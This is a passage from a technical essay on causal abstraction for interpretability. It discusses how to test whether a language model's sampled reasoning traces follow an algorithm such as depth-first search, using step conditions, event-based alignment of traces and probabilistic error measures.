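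The theorem covers only interventions that hold a quantity fixed at all times, and Rubenstein and colleagues note that allowing a larger set would make the transformation inexact. It also assumes that any random noise stays the same over time. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (2018) looks for a comparable summary of processes with fresh noise at each step, which are more like sampled text, and reports a negative result for equilibrium values. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) adds that ordinary causal models may not fully capture how an equilibrium responds to interventions, and proposes a different class of models.

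### Checking one step at a time

The claim that a language model searches and backtracks is about its steps, so the passes have to stay separate. We can keep them separate without an infinite grid by comparing one step of the network with one step of the algorithm.

Let $s$ be the complete state of the generation between two steps. It consists of the text so far and the contents of the cache. Let $L(s)$ be the state after the network has written the tokens of one more step. For the moment we assume that the program always takes the highest-scoring token, so that $L(s)$ is a single state. A translation $\alpha$ turns states of the generation into states of the algorithm, and $F$ carries out one step of the algorithm. The condition is

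$$\alpha(L(s)) = F(\alpha(s))$$

The model must also end its text at $s$ exactly when the algorithm halts at $\alpha(s)$, and the two must give the same answer.

If the condition holds for every state that can arise, it covers runs of any length. Applying it twice gives $\alpha(L(L(s))) = F(\alpha(L(s))) = F(F(\alpha(s)))$, and we can repeat the argument for any number of steps. Now suppose we edit the network's state between steps, and this edit $e$ corresponds to an edit $\omega(e)$ to the algorithm's state, so that $\alpha(e(s)) = \omega(e)(\alpha(s))$. All later states then match too, provided that the step condition also holds for edited states. We thus recover the equation for whole runs, at least for interventions between steps, without fixing the number of variables.

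Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose nearly the same condition for a single pass through a network. They divide the network and the proposed algorithm into the same number of components. For inputs $x$ from a chosen distribution, with $t_{\le i}(x)$ for the network's activations after component $i$ and $h_i$ for the matching part of the algorithm, they require

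$$\Pr_x\big[\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))\big] \ge 1-\epsilon$$

Every component here has its own translation $\alpha_i$. A loop needs a single $\alpha$ that works at every step, which is much stricter. If the translation could change between steps, a researcher could fit a separate one to each step, and success on the first 50 steps would be no evidence of success on the 51st.

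Their condition also covers only undisturbed inputs, but two further axioms involve interventions. Palumbo and colleagues use a second translation, $\gamma$, to turn the algorithm's values back into activations, so that they can replace part of the network's computation with the algorithm's. The network's output should then stay the same. This is a good check that the network can use the algorithm's values, but it doesn't test what happens when a value differs from the one the input would produce.

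The stopping rule needs a separate check, because two algorithms can take the same steps but stop at different times. Bubble sort never needs more than $k-1$ passes to sort a list of $k$ numbers, so we could write a version that always makes exactly that many. On the list 3, 2, 1, this version stops after two passes. The usual version makes the same two passes, then a third, and stops because it finds nothing to swap. A reasoning model that answers as soon as it finds a solution differs in the same way from one that rechecks its work first. If a run hits its length limit, the surrounding program ended it, so the ending is not evidence of which stopping rule the model follows.

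### Simulation and abstract interpretation

Computer scientists have long used conditions of this form. A simulation relation pairs the states of a detailed system with the states of a simpler one. If two states are paired and the detailed system takes a step, the simpler system must be able to take a step that leads to another pair. The step condition above is the special case in which every state of the generation has exactly one partner and each system has only one possible next step.

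Compilers show why a looser relation is useful. One line of a program may become dozens of machine instructions, and most of the states in between correspond to nothing in the original program. The looser relation allows the simpler system to stay in the same state during those instructions, which computer scientists call stuttering. We need the same allowance for text, because the search makes a single move while the model writes the several tokens of "5×7=35". But a model that produced filler forever would never finish a step, so it would never violate the condition. We therefore have to require separately that every step ends.

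Abstract interpretation, a general theory of approximating what programs do, inspired the axioms of Palumbo and colleagues. Cousot and Cousot introduced it in the late 1970s. Such an analysis might track a range for each variable instead of its exact value. Loops are difficult to analyze because the number of repetitions may be unknown. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes the usual remedy, called widening, which approximates the result of repeating the loop. For example, if a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 1 with each repetition, the analysis can find the ranges 0 to 1 and 0 to 2, then jump to "0 or more", which is true for any number of repetitions.

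Geiger and colleagues regard abstract interpretation as a special case of constructive abstraction in which the models have no cycles and each high-level variable stands for one low-level variable. The two match most closely when the abstract prediction is exact, because the step condition requires equality and a range only has to contain the true value. A claim such as "the pool never holds more than three numbers" could be true throughout a trace without determining which move comes next.

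### Small errors over many steps

A trained network will probably violate the step condition some of the time. Palumbo and colleagues prove that if each component disagrees with its counterpart on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, then after $n$ components the network and the algorithm disagree on at most a fraction $n\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, this bound reaches 100% at the hundredth component and no longer guarantees any agreement. If mismatches were independent across components, the network and the algorithm would still agree on at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ of inputs, or about 37% after 100 components.

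For long traces, such a guarantee requires a very low error rate per step. The shortest average output that Wang and colleagues measured on hard mathematics problems was 22,200 tokens. If a step takes 100 tokens, that is 222 steps, and guaranteeing 90% agreement at the end requires an error rate of no more than 0.045% per step. Palumbo and colleagues estimate $\epsilon$ by counting failures on test inputs. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, a researcher would need about 6,700 independent tests with no failures.

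The true error may be much smaller than the bound, because later steps can undo earlier mistakes. Palumbo and colleagues found an example in a small network that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. Each formula combines ten conditions on up to five true-or-false variables. Their proposed algorithm reads the conditions, evaluates the formula under various assignments of true and false, and answers yes if any assignment makes it true. The evaluations differed from the network's on 18.2% of formulas, but the final answers differed on only 1.3%, because one successful assignment is enough for a yes.

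They then damaged the reading stage of the algorithm by replacing each condition with a random one 1% of the time. When they checked each stage separately, the later two had the same error rates as before, since each received correct input from the network. When they ran the algorithm from the start, its final error rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. The test therefore has to compare the algorithm with the network over complete runs as well as single steps.

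Whether a mistake gets corrected depends on the algorithm. Bubble sort repairs a wrong comparison in a later pass. A search that loses 3×7 from its list of untried moves never gets it back and ends without a solution.

### The number puzzle as a step rule

For the puzzle with 3, 5 and 7, we can take each row of the earlier table as the state after one step. The row contains the current pool and the moves still untried from it, but $\alpha$ must return more than that. When 3 and 35 are left and no moves remain, the search goes back to 3, 5, 7 and continues with 3×7. If we had removed 3×7 from the list for 3, 5, 7 beforehand, the pool would still be 3 and 35 and its list would still be empty, but the search would continue with 3×5. If $\alpha$ returned only the row's contents, the same translated state would have two successors, and no function $F$ could describe the step.

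The translated state must therefore include the outer list of untried moves, which the search sets aside while it works on 3 and 35. More generally, it must contain everything that the algorithm's next step depends on. Ibeling and Icard study causal models with this property, in which each variable depends only on those at the previous moment, and prove that influence across a longer time always passes through some variable in between. If the outer list affects what the network does after the search returns to it, then the network's state must preserve the relevant information while the text is about 35 and 3. The network doesn't have to store the list itself, because the text already contains the moves the model has tried, and the untried ones can be worked out from them.

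So we let $\alpha$ read the pool and the tried moves from the text and fill in the rest of the list. Every step of the undisturbed trace then agrees with depth-first search, even for the network that settled on 3×7+5 at the start. A step-by-step comparison on undisturbed traces therefore shows only that the algorithm matches the text.

The two networks behave differently when we edit their states. If we change the leftover number from 3 to 9, as before, the search halts at 35−9=26. The settled network instead goes back and writes 3×7=21, which violates both the step condition and the stopping rule.

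The definition can be stated for an algorithm that loops, but a real model may not have a translation that satisfies it. The network might represent the pool one way near the start of a trace and another way thousands of tokens later. It might search for a while and then recall or guess the rest, in which case $F$ would describe only part of the run. Even if the model searches throughout, a researcher has to decide where in the text each step ends before testing anything, and the same move may take one line in one run and a whole paragraph in another.

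## How can the steps of an algorithm be matched to traces of different lengths?

An interchange intervention needs a matching place in both runs. The shapes network always has one, but two traces of the same search have no common layout. Suppose a model solves the puzzle with 3, 5 and 7 twice, once tersely and once with more talk. If we count every word, number, sign and punctuation mark as one token, the two traces compare as follows:

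| Move | Terse trace | Tokens | Wordy trace | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×7 | 5×7=35. | 1–6 | Try the largest product: 5×7=35. That leaves 3. | 1–15 |
| 35+3 | 35+3=38, | 7–12 | 35+3=38, too big. | 16–24 |
| 35−3 | 35−3=32, | 13–18 | 35−3=32, no. | 25–32 |
| 35+3 again | absent | | Check the sum again: 35+3=38. | 33–43 |
| 35×3 | 35×3=105. | 19–24 | absent | |
| return | absent | | Go back. | 44–46 |
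| 3×7 | 3×7=21. | 25–30 | 3×7=21. | 47–52 |
| 21+5 | 21+5=26. | 31–36 | 21+5=26. | 53–58 |

Most readers would call both traces depth-first search, but token 29 is the 21 that leads to the solution in the terse trace and the 32 from a failed subtraction in the wordy one. Swapping activations at token 29 would therefore exchange the values of two different variables, and the algorithm gives no prediction for the result of that swap.

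### Matching by position

The simplest approach is to compare only texts of equal length. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding the parts of a network that carry out a task, enforces this because some of its methods subtract the activations for one text from those for the other at every position.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) shows what can be lost by comparing only runs of equal length. Garg and Beck damaged prompts by deleting words, replacing them with common ones such as "the", scrambling their letters or inserting irrelevant sentences, and examined when five pretrained models still answered correctly. To find out which positions mattered, they copied activations from the run on the clean prompt into the run on the damaged one. Deletions and insertions change the number of tokens, so they did this only for replacement and scrambling, and excluded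 any pairs whose token counts still differed. Their supplement contradicts itself on whether replacement preserves length, but this exclusion means the compared prompts had equal lengths either way. The patching results therefore leave out deletion, one of the two kinds of damage that reduced accuracy most.

Using only pairs of equal length does more harm with reasoning traces, because their length depends on the number of dead ends as well as on wording. Such pairs would mostly have the same number of dead ends and similar wording. In those runs, a network that backtracks after a fixed number of tokens can't be distinguished from one that backtracks when it has no moves left.

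Another option is to pad the shorter text with blanks. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, a formal account of what it means for a language model to simulate a coin toss, extends every output to the full length the model can handle. With $\varepsilon$ for the blank and $r_i$ for the random number behind draw $i$, the mechanism for each token becomes

$$w_i = \begin{cases} \varepsilon & \text{if the end token has already appeared} \\ \mathrm{Sample}\big(P(\cdot \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}),\, r_i\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

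If we pad every trace with blanks to the same length, the translation from text to algorithm always has the same number of arguments. The bubble-sort model also uses padding, and Geiger and colleagues compare its blank value to an empty square on a Turing machine's tape. For a model that can handle a million tokens, the terse trace would need more than 999,000 blanks. Simmons concedes that nobody would look at them all and suggests a smaller maximum length. A more serious problem is that blanks at the end don't line up the steps, because token 29 stays where it was. We could line them up by inserting blanks between steps, but only if we already knew where each step began.

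Some experiments avoid matching steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies an activation from any point in a model's written reasoning into the last position of a prompt that asks for the answer directly. This works for traces of any length and can show whether the activation helps the model answer, but not whether it serves as a list of untried moves, because the run that receives it contains no search. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patches every token of a trace and averages the effects by part of speech. That reduces noise, but in the puzzle it would presumably average the effect of patching the 35 from the dead end with the effect of patching the 21 from the solution, since both are numerals.

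### Matching by event

We can instead identify a variable by what happens in the trace, such as "the result of the second product of two starting numbers". Let $e(w_1,\dots,w_t)$ be 1 if token $t$ completes such a product, and 0 otherwise. The position of the $k$-th one is

$$T_k = \min\Big\{t : \sum_{s=1}^{t} e(w_1,\dots,w_s) = k\Big\}$$

For the second product, the position $T_2$ is 29 in the terse trace and 51 in the wordy one, and the token at that position is 21 in both. An interchange intervention copies the activations at $T_2$ in the source run to $T_2$ in the base run. If a run has fewer than $k$ such products, the variable is blank. A blank can itself be a prediction. For example, the second product should never appear after the leftover is changed from 3 to 9.

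We need to choose an event that identifies the same step in both traces. "The fourth calculation" doesn't, because it is 35×3 in one trace and a repeated 35+3 in the other. "The first return" doesn't work either if we look for an announcement, because in the terse trace the model goes back without announcing it. We would have to define a return by content, as the start of a new move from 3, 5 and 7 after the model has tried 35.

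Researchers have used a related solution, labelled spans of text, to study circuits. A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that carries out one task. Automatic methods for finding circuits usually score each connection by its effect on the answer and add up the scores over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identified two faults in adding up the scores. A connection with opposite effects at two positions can score near zero, and one with a small effect everywhere can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. They measured the first fault in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must name the person who receives a drink. Allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% when they ran one method on different samples of the data.

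Keeping positions separate is easy when all examples share a template. For other data, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, which is a list of labelled spans that every example contains in the same order. In sentences about how long something lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both fill the span for the subject, although one is longer. A connection $e$ between two spans gets the score

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

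where $D$ is the dataset, $f_x(e)$ contains the token-level connections between those spans in example $x$, and $g_x$ gives their individual scores. The resulting circuits reproduced the models' answers with far fewer connections than circuits that ignore position. Effects can still cancel within a span, because the formula adds them up there.

Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the schemas and apply them. Its labels didn't always suit the network under study. In a task about years, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in one span. When it also had information on which tokens most affected the network's answer, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human designers had, and small circuits became more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that there is no gold standard for schemas.

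The fixed order is a greater obstacle for reasoning. Our two traces don't share a schema at the level of moves, because one has a repeated sum and an announced return, and the other has an extra product. Runs with different numbers of dead ends would differ even more.

The sentence is a natural unit for generated text, and *Thought Anchors* (2025), for example, uses sentence categories. But a category such as "calculation" is too coarse to be a variable of the search. It would cover both 3×7=21 and 3×5=15, which lead to different next moves, so the variable must also record the numbers. A sentence may also contain several moves, as in "35 and 3 give only 38, 32 or 105".

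### Translating the trace into a program

Writing a trace as a program removes differences in wording, because each line computes a named value however many words the model used for that step. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, used programs to choose worked examples for prompts. A language model solved each training problem in words and wrote a matching Python program in the same response. If the answer was right, the team looked for three other problems with the same structure. A language model, told not to change the formulas, put each new problem's numbers into the program, and the team ran it. For mathematics, they kept the original reasoning only if the program solved all three problems.

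In one example, ducks lay 16 eggs, and their owner eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The program computes (16−3−4)×2. By the same formula, a farm that produces 40 gallons of milk, uses 5 and 10, and sells the rest at 3 dollars a gallon earns 75 dollars. But the model that inserted the new numbers also rearranged the formula and got −5, so the filter discarded a sound solution.

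With Llama-3-8B, 86% of the mathematics examples passed a check of the answer alone, and 52% passed the filter. The filter's benefit depended on the test. On the hardest version of GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with added clauses, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.28% with the filtered examples and 58.12% with those chosen by answer alone. On problems like those in the training set, the gain was 0.16 points, within the variation between repeated runs. When the program had to solve five similar problems instead of three, the score on the hardest set fell to 56.32%, which Ye and colleagues attribute to less similar comparison problems and less varied examples.

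These results concern which examples make good prompts. The intervention changes the numbers in the program and reruns it, without touching the network that wrote the reasoning. The program would pass even if the text came from the network that selected 3×7+5 at the start. Ye and colleagues consider passing necessary but not sufficient for reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it produced the answer. Calling it necessary seems too strong, because a model might follow the rule "multiply the smallest and largest numbers, then add the middle one", which gives 26 here but fails on most other puzzles. The filter would reject this reasoning even if it described exactly what the model did.

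To test the network itself, we would have to connect each line of the program to tokens or activations and intervene on both. The program would supply a definite list of variables, but the translator might add steps that the text lacks. For example, the wordy trace does not include 35×3. If the translator writes the dead end as a loop over sum, difference and product, the program will include that step and describe a more thorough search than the trace contains.

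Ye and colleagues call it "silent repair" when the translation turns flawed reasoning into a correct program. Three annotators compared 2,000 pairs of reasoning and program and judged that the steps corresponded in 95.5% of them, but Ye and colleagues note that this comparison can't detect silent repair. The annotators also inspected 500 examples that had passed the filter and found no faulty reasoning, so the rate of faulty reasoning among such examples is below 0.76% with 95% confidence. That is reassuring for short school problems, but a translator has much more to tidy up in a long trace with repeated and abandoned steps.

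### Labels that depend on later text

Using events, spans, sentences or program lines requires deciding where each step begins. If a person or a language model decides this after reading the finished trace, the labels can depend on text that the model under study wrote after the intervention.

Suppose we change the leftover number from 3 to 9, and the model writes 35+9=44, 35−9=26, 3×7=21 and 21+5=26. Depth-first search should have stopped at the first 26. The run passes if a reader who expects a search labels the remaining steps as a check of the answer, but it fails if another reader labels them as more searching. This freedom makes a wrong description more likely to pass. If the description has a 20% chance of matching under any one way of dividing the trace, and a labeller can choose among five independent ways, the chance that at least one matches is $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. Real alternatives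 overlap, so the increase would usually be smaller.

Hindsight also conflicts with the step condition, even when the labeller is unbiased. The translation $\alpha$ can use only the state of the generation at a given moment. If it also uses later text, an edit near the end of the trace can change the value of a variable near the beginning, which is impossible in an algorithm that runs forward in time. Hindsight also creates a practical problem, because a researcher who wants to intervene at the second product has to recognise it while the model is still writing. The schemas of Haklay and colleagues don't have these problems because the prompts are complete before the network runs, and patching activations leaves the words unchanged.

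Researchers can remove much of this freedom by choosing the rule before they run the experiment. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) uses a very simple rule that starts a new step after each line break. During training, it deletes each step with a probability of 15%. It counts a generated trace as valid if each of its steps matches one in a reference solution token for token, in the same order. If the terse trace were the reference, a generated trace could omit 35×3 but could not repeat 35+3 or reword it. This rule suits tiny models that have learned a single format, but free-form text needs a rule that can recognise the same calculation in different phrasings.

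The rule should also use only the text so far, as the formula for $T_k$ does. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a training method that attaches each reasoning step to the earliest point in the question where the preceding words are enough to infer it. On some tasks, however, a stronger language model chooses that point for a step that has already been written, so the choice depends on the step as well as the preceding words.

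We can test for hindsight by cutting a trace, sampling several continuations and labelling each complete text separately. The labels before the cut should be the same every time. A rule may need a few more tokens to recognise a step, because a 3 could begin either 3×7 or 3×5, but then the intervention must also come after those tokens.

When labels require judgement, several annotators should mark the boundaries independently, without knowing the algorithm's prediction or whether anyone has altered the run. Researchers should measure agreement on the boundaries, because agreement across all tokens is high even when people mark boundaries at random. For example, two people who each mark 10 out of 1,000 tokens at random will agree on about 98% of the tokens.

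Some runs don't fit the labelling rule. Haklay and colleagues allowed up to 10% of examples to be dropped for this reason, which is reasonable for ordinary prompts. After an intervention, however, a trace may be impossible to divide into steps because the model has stopped following the algorithm. If 60 of 100 altered runs match the prediction, 20 contradict it and 20 can't be divided, agreement is 75% when the runs that can't be divided are left out and 60% when they count as failures.

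## What does a correct description require when tokens are sampled at random?

Once a researcher has a rule for dividing traces into moves, they can apply the test from the shapes network by making matching changes to the network and the algorithm and counting how often both make the same next move. But when text is sampled, this count can favor a wrong algorithm over a correct one, even before any changes are made. Suppose that with 3 and 35 left, the model tries the sum first in 70% of its rollouts and the difference first in 30%. An algorithm that chooses at random with exactly these probabilities describes the choice perfectly, but its move matches the model's with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, the same rate at which two unaltered rollouts of the model match each other. An algorithm that always tries the sum first scores 70%, although it is wrong about the other 30% of rollouts.

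The count is also poor at detecting the effect of an intervention. The moves differ in 42% of pairs even without an intervention, so a different move after one is weak evidence that the intervention caused the difference.

### Chance as an input variable

The equation from the shapes example requires a definite state on each side. Simmons meets this requirement by moving the randomness out of the sampler. For each draw, a generator picks $r_i$, the random number in the formula for padded traces, uniformly between 0 and 1. $\mathrm{Sample}$ is then a fixed function of $r_i$ and the next-token distribution.

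One such function divides the line from 0 to 1 among the possible tokens, giving each a segment as long as its probability. In our example, the sum covers 0 to 0.7 and the difference covers 0.7 to 1, so a random number of 0.42 leads to the sum and 0.91 leads to the difference. The prompt and the random numbers are now input variables, and together they determine the whole text, with or without an intervention. Simmons notes that this approach covers the common methods that sample only from the most likely tokens, but that methods searching over whole sequences take more work.

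Other functions would also work. We could lay the tokens out in a different order, or use the Gumbel-Max method that *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes, which adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest result. Any given text is equally likely under all of these methods, but they can produce different texts when a researcher reuses the same random numbers in an altered run.

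When random numbers are an input, "matching results" could mean that the network and the algorithm agree for every value of those numbers, or only that they produce each result with the same probability.

### The coin-toss example

Simmons's *Heads or Tails* uses the second meaning. Its subject is simulation: a language model simulates a coin for some observer if the observer's causal model of the coin is an abstraction of the language model. The observer has a causal model $M_O$ of the coin, a probability distribution $\mathrm{Pr}_O$ over the coin's starting state, a set of prompts that represent the toss, and a translation $\tau$ from generated tokens to outcomes. With $M_L$ for the language model and $\mathrm{Pr}_L$ for the distribution over its prompts and random numbers, the exact condition is

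$$M_O(\mathrm{Pr}_O) = \tau\big(M_L(\mathrm{Pr}_L)\big)$$

Both sides of the comparison are probability distributions over the coin's possible outcomes. The approximate version requires the distance between them to be less than some $\varepsilon$, where both the distance measure and $\varepsilon$ are chosen.

The observer's coin starts in a heads-causing or a tails-causing state with equal probability, and this state determines how it lands. The observer is equally likely to write "flip a coin", "toss a coin" or "simulate a coin", and translates the token "Heads" as heads and "Tails" as tails. Simmons first considers a model that gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49 on every prompt, which narrowly fails the exact condition. For the approximate version, Simmons uses total variation distance, which with two outcomes is the difference between the model's probability of heads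 and the coin's. Sampling from the model's two most likely tokens gave a measured distance of about 0.011, close to the 0.01 that the probabilities imply. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, produced "Heads" every time and gave a distance of 0.5.

Another model fails because it writes "Heads" 90% of the time. A third writes "H" and "T" with equal probability, and fails because the translation doesn't cover those tokens. Simmons suggests that this failure is arguably the observer's fault, and adding two entries to the translation fixes it. The successful model writes "Heads" and "Tails" with probability one half each on all three prompts.

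That model does more than the definition requires. The condition averages over the prompts, so a model would also pass if it wrote "Heads" 90% of the time after "flip a coin", 10% after "toss a coin" and 50% after "simulate a coin".

Besides the padding for texts of different lengths, an appendix covers conversations, where everything written before a turn is treated as the input to that turn and each turn is scored separately. The same method would work for the moves of a search, and would amount to comparing probabilities at each step.

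One limit of the coin example as a test of an algorithm is that it uses no interventions, which Simmons leaves out for brevity. The coin's causal model does allow an intervention that puts the coin in a heads-causing state, after which it always lands heads. But the three prompts are the same for both starting states, so the successful model would still write "Tails" half the time unless the observer switched to other prompts. Its success therefore establishes no more than an ordinary statistical test of fairness would.

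The second limit is in the definition itself, which averages over the observer's interventions before comparing anything. Suppose a researcher changes the leftover number in the puzzle from 3 to either 9 or 4, equally often. Depth-first search stops after the change to 9, because 35−9=26, and goes back after the change to 4, because 39, 31 and 140 all miss the target. A network that did the reverse would also stop in half of the edited runs. If the comparison counts only how often runs stop, the averages are equal even though the description is wrong under both edits.

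### Agreement under each intervention

The original definition of an exact transformation excludes this. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* deals with probabilistic models from the outset, and its condition applies to each intervention $i$ separately:

$$\tau\big(P_L^{\,i}\big) = P_H^{\,\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every allowed intervention } i$$

This applies the earlier equation for single states to distributions. $P_L^{\,i}$ and $P_H^{\,\omega(i)}$ are the distributions of the network's and the algorithm's states after the intervention. The network with the reversed reactions fails this condition twice.

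Even so, the condition can be too easy to satisfy. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, the preprint of their 2019 paper, take two completely unrelated models and allow no interventions except the one that changes nothing. They give each model a single possible input, so that each always ends in one particular state, and translate every state of either model into the state in which the other one ends. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to require a match for every possible distribution over the low-level model's inputs, with a suitable distribution on the other side. They prove that this is the same as requiring one fixed translation $\tau_U$ of inputs for which

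$$\tau\big(L(u, i)\big) = H\big(\tau_U(u),\ \omega(i)\big) \quad \text{for every input } u \text{ and every allowed } i$$

This is agreement on each individual run. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) replies that the criticism doesn't apply to its framework, which requires consistency under interventions independently of the probabilities.

For a language model, $u$ contains both the prompt and all the random numbers, and the objection applies more strongly to the prompt. Researchers choose the prompts, and a convenient choice can hide a fault, as when every puzzle lists its numbers in ascending order. Since the random numbers are uniformly distributed by design, it seems reasonable to keep that distribution fixed while requiring a match for any selection of prompts.

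That concession has a drawback. Suppose that a random number below 0.5 leads the network to try the sum first in an unaltered run, but the difference first after an edit changes the leftover to 9. An algorithm that tosses one coin and reacts to it the same way in both runs can match the network's probabilities, which are 50% for each order before and after the edit. But no single translation of random numbers makes the two agree in both runs, because 0.2 would have to stand for "sum first" before the edit and "difference first" after it.

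*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) uses a standard hierarchy of causal questions: what we can infer from observing a system, what happens if we intervene, and what would have happened in a given case if something had been different. It defines separate abstraction errors for the first two, each the largest mismatch over all choices of variables, and leaves the third aside. Answers at one level don't generally determine answers at a higher level. A network with reversed reactions can match the algorithm in unaltered runs but fail under interventions. The network with the reversed random numbers matches the algorithm under interventions but differs from it in what the same run would have done if something had been changed.

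Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, also treat counterfactual abstraction as a separate case within a general theory. According to *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), Xia and Bareinboim's 2024 account covers all three levels for probabilistic models. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) sets the strictest condition, requiring the two models to match for every value of the random inputs, and measures the error separately for each high-level intervention. A claim that a sampled trace follows a search procedure needs a test at the middle level or higher, because the settled network also passes in unaltered runs.

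### Measuring the mismatch

No description of a trained network will match its probabilities exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends its worst-case measure to probabilistic models. For each intervention, the measure averages the distance between the translated result and the algorithm's result over the random inputs. The score is the largest of these averages, under the translation of inputs that makes it smallest. According to the paper, the score is zero exactly when the distributions match under every intervention. A zero score does seem to imply that the distributions match, but the converse seems to fail. In the example with reversed random numbers, the distributions match before and after the edit, but every translation fails to match the network on at least half of the random numbers either before or after the edit, so the score can't be zero.

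Using the worst case can also be too strict. In the paper's example, a thermostat is set to 70°F. Some arrangement of the air would superheat one corner, freeze the rest and still average 70°F, but a heater with a fan wouldn't produce it. A second version of the measure therefore averages over the detailed ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, weighted by how likely they are, and then takes the worst result across high-level interventions. In the puzzle, a researcher could copy a leftover of 9 from many different source runs. This measure averages over those sources, but it differs most sharply from Simmons's definition in never averaging a change to 9 with a change to 4.

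Averaging over sources is informative only if the sources have similar effects. Rubenstein and colleagues' paper on exact transformations describes studies that raised patients' total cholesterol through diet and reached contradictory conclusions about heart disease. According to the consensus the paper cites, one type of cholesterol is harmful and the other protective, so the result depended on which type a diet raised.

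Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, also put a distribution over the ways of carrying out an intervention, but they measure error by how easily the two models can be told apart. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a sample comes from the network or the algorithm. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the information, in bits, that the sample reveals about the coin. The square root of this divergence is a distance between 0 and 1, and the error of a description is the largest such distance over all interventions. Rischel and Weichwald describe this as a game in which a player who knows the intervention sees the result and states how likely it is to have come from the network. We could play this game with moves from translated traces, provided the labelling has removed any format differences that would reveal the source.

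Rischel and Weichwald chose this distance because the more familiar Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can mislead when someone simplifies a model in stages. KL divergence is the average, over samples from one distribution, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each sample is under that distribution than under the other. In their example, two air conditioners affect a room's temperature. For a particular intervention, ignoring one changes the prediction by 0.22, and ignoring the other as well changes it by a further 0.39. But the divergence between the first and last models is 1.52, far more than the sum of the two changes. The first model predicts a temperature above the lowest setting in 39% of cases, and the last predicts it in 0.01%. With their own measure, the stages have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the overall error of 0.37 is less than their sum, which they prove is always the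 case.

### How the mismatch grows with length

KL divergence is still the clearest way to see what happens over a long trace, where we compare two models directly and don't need to chain simplifications. Let $P$ be the network's distribution over texts of $n$ tokens and $Q$ the distribution that a description predicts. (A search predicts moves and not words, so for this comparison we also need a rule for how it words them.) The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities. The logarithm of $P/Q$ is therefore a sum, and averaging it over texts from the network gives

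$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{w_{<t} \sim P}\Big[ D\big(P(\cdot \mid w_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid w_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

where $w_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The total divergence is exactly the sum of the expected divergences per token.

A divergence of 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per token is small, about the error from describing a fifty-fifty choice as 57 to 43. Over 2,000 tokens, the total is 20 nats. On a geometric average, a trace from the network is then $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely under the network as under the description. For the 22,200-token traces considered earlier, the total would be 222 nats. Simmons's slightly biased coin is only 0.0002 nats from a fair one, so it would take 100,000 tosses to reach 20 nats.

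Rischel and Weichwald prove that the total error of a sequence of steps is at most the sum of the errors of its steps. The distance they use never exceeds 1, so once that sum reaches 1, the bound no longer rules out any mismatch. With the 57-to-43 error, which has a distance of about 0.06 at each token, this happens at the 17th token.

Translating both texts into coarser events cannot increase the KL divergence, because merging outcomes can remove differences but not create them. Suppose a 2,000-token trace contains 40 moves, and the description is off by 0.01 nats per move. The divergence between the two sequences of moves is then 0.4 nats, however badly the description predicts the wording. By a standard inequality, the probabilities of any event differ by at most 45 percentage points, whereas a divergence of 20 nats would give no useful limit.

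Rischel and Weichwald prove that their distance can't grow under further translation either. Some other measures can grow, such as those based on how far probability has to move between outcomes. If two outcomes are one unit apart and relabelling puts them two units apart, the distance probability has to move between them doubles.

The reduction is useful when the translation discards only differences in wording, but it can also hide a wrong description. If we translate every trace into its final answer, the divergence on our puzzle is zero for every correct method. A small divergence therefore means little until we know which events the translation keeps. The sum above also weights each state by how often the network reaches it without intervention, so a state that occurs only under an intervention contributes nothing. Testing the causal claim therefore requires computing a separate divergence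 for each intervention.

### The step condition with probabilities

With sampling, one step leads to a distribution of next states, so the step condition for deterministic loops becomes

$$\sum_{s' :\, \alpha(s') = b} P(s' \mid s) = F(b \mid a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ with } \alpha(s) = a$$

Here $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that the generation moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ in one step, and $F(b \mid a)$ is the probability that the algorithm moves from $a$ to $b$. All states of the generation that translate to $a$ must give the same probabilities for the next translated state. Probability theorists call this property lumpability, because it lets us lump states together and still predict the next step from the lump alone. Lorenz and Tull get an equation of the same form by applying abstraction to the individual mechanisms of a causal model. They believe this stronger kind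 of causal abstraction is new, and leave open how often typical examples satisfy it.

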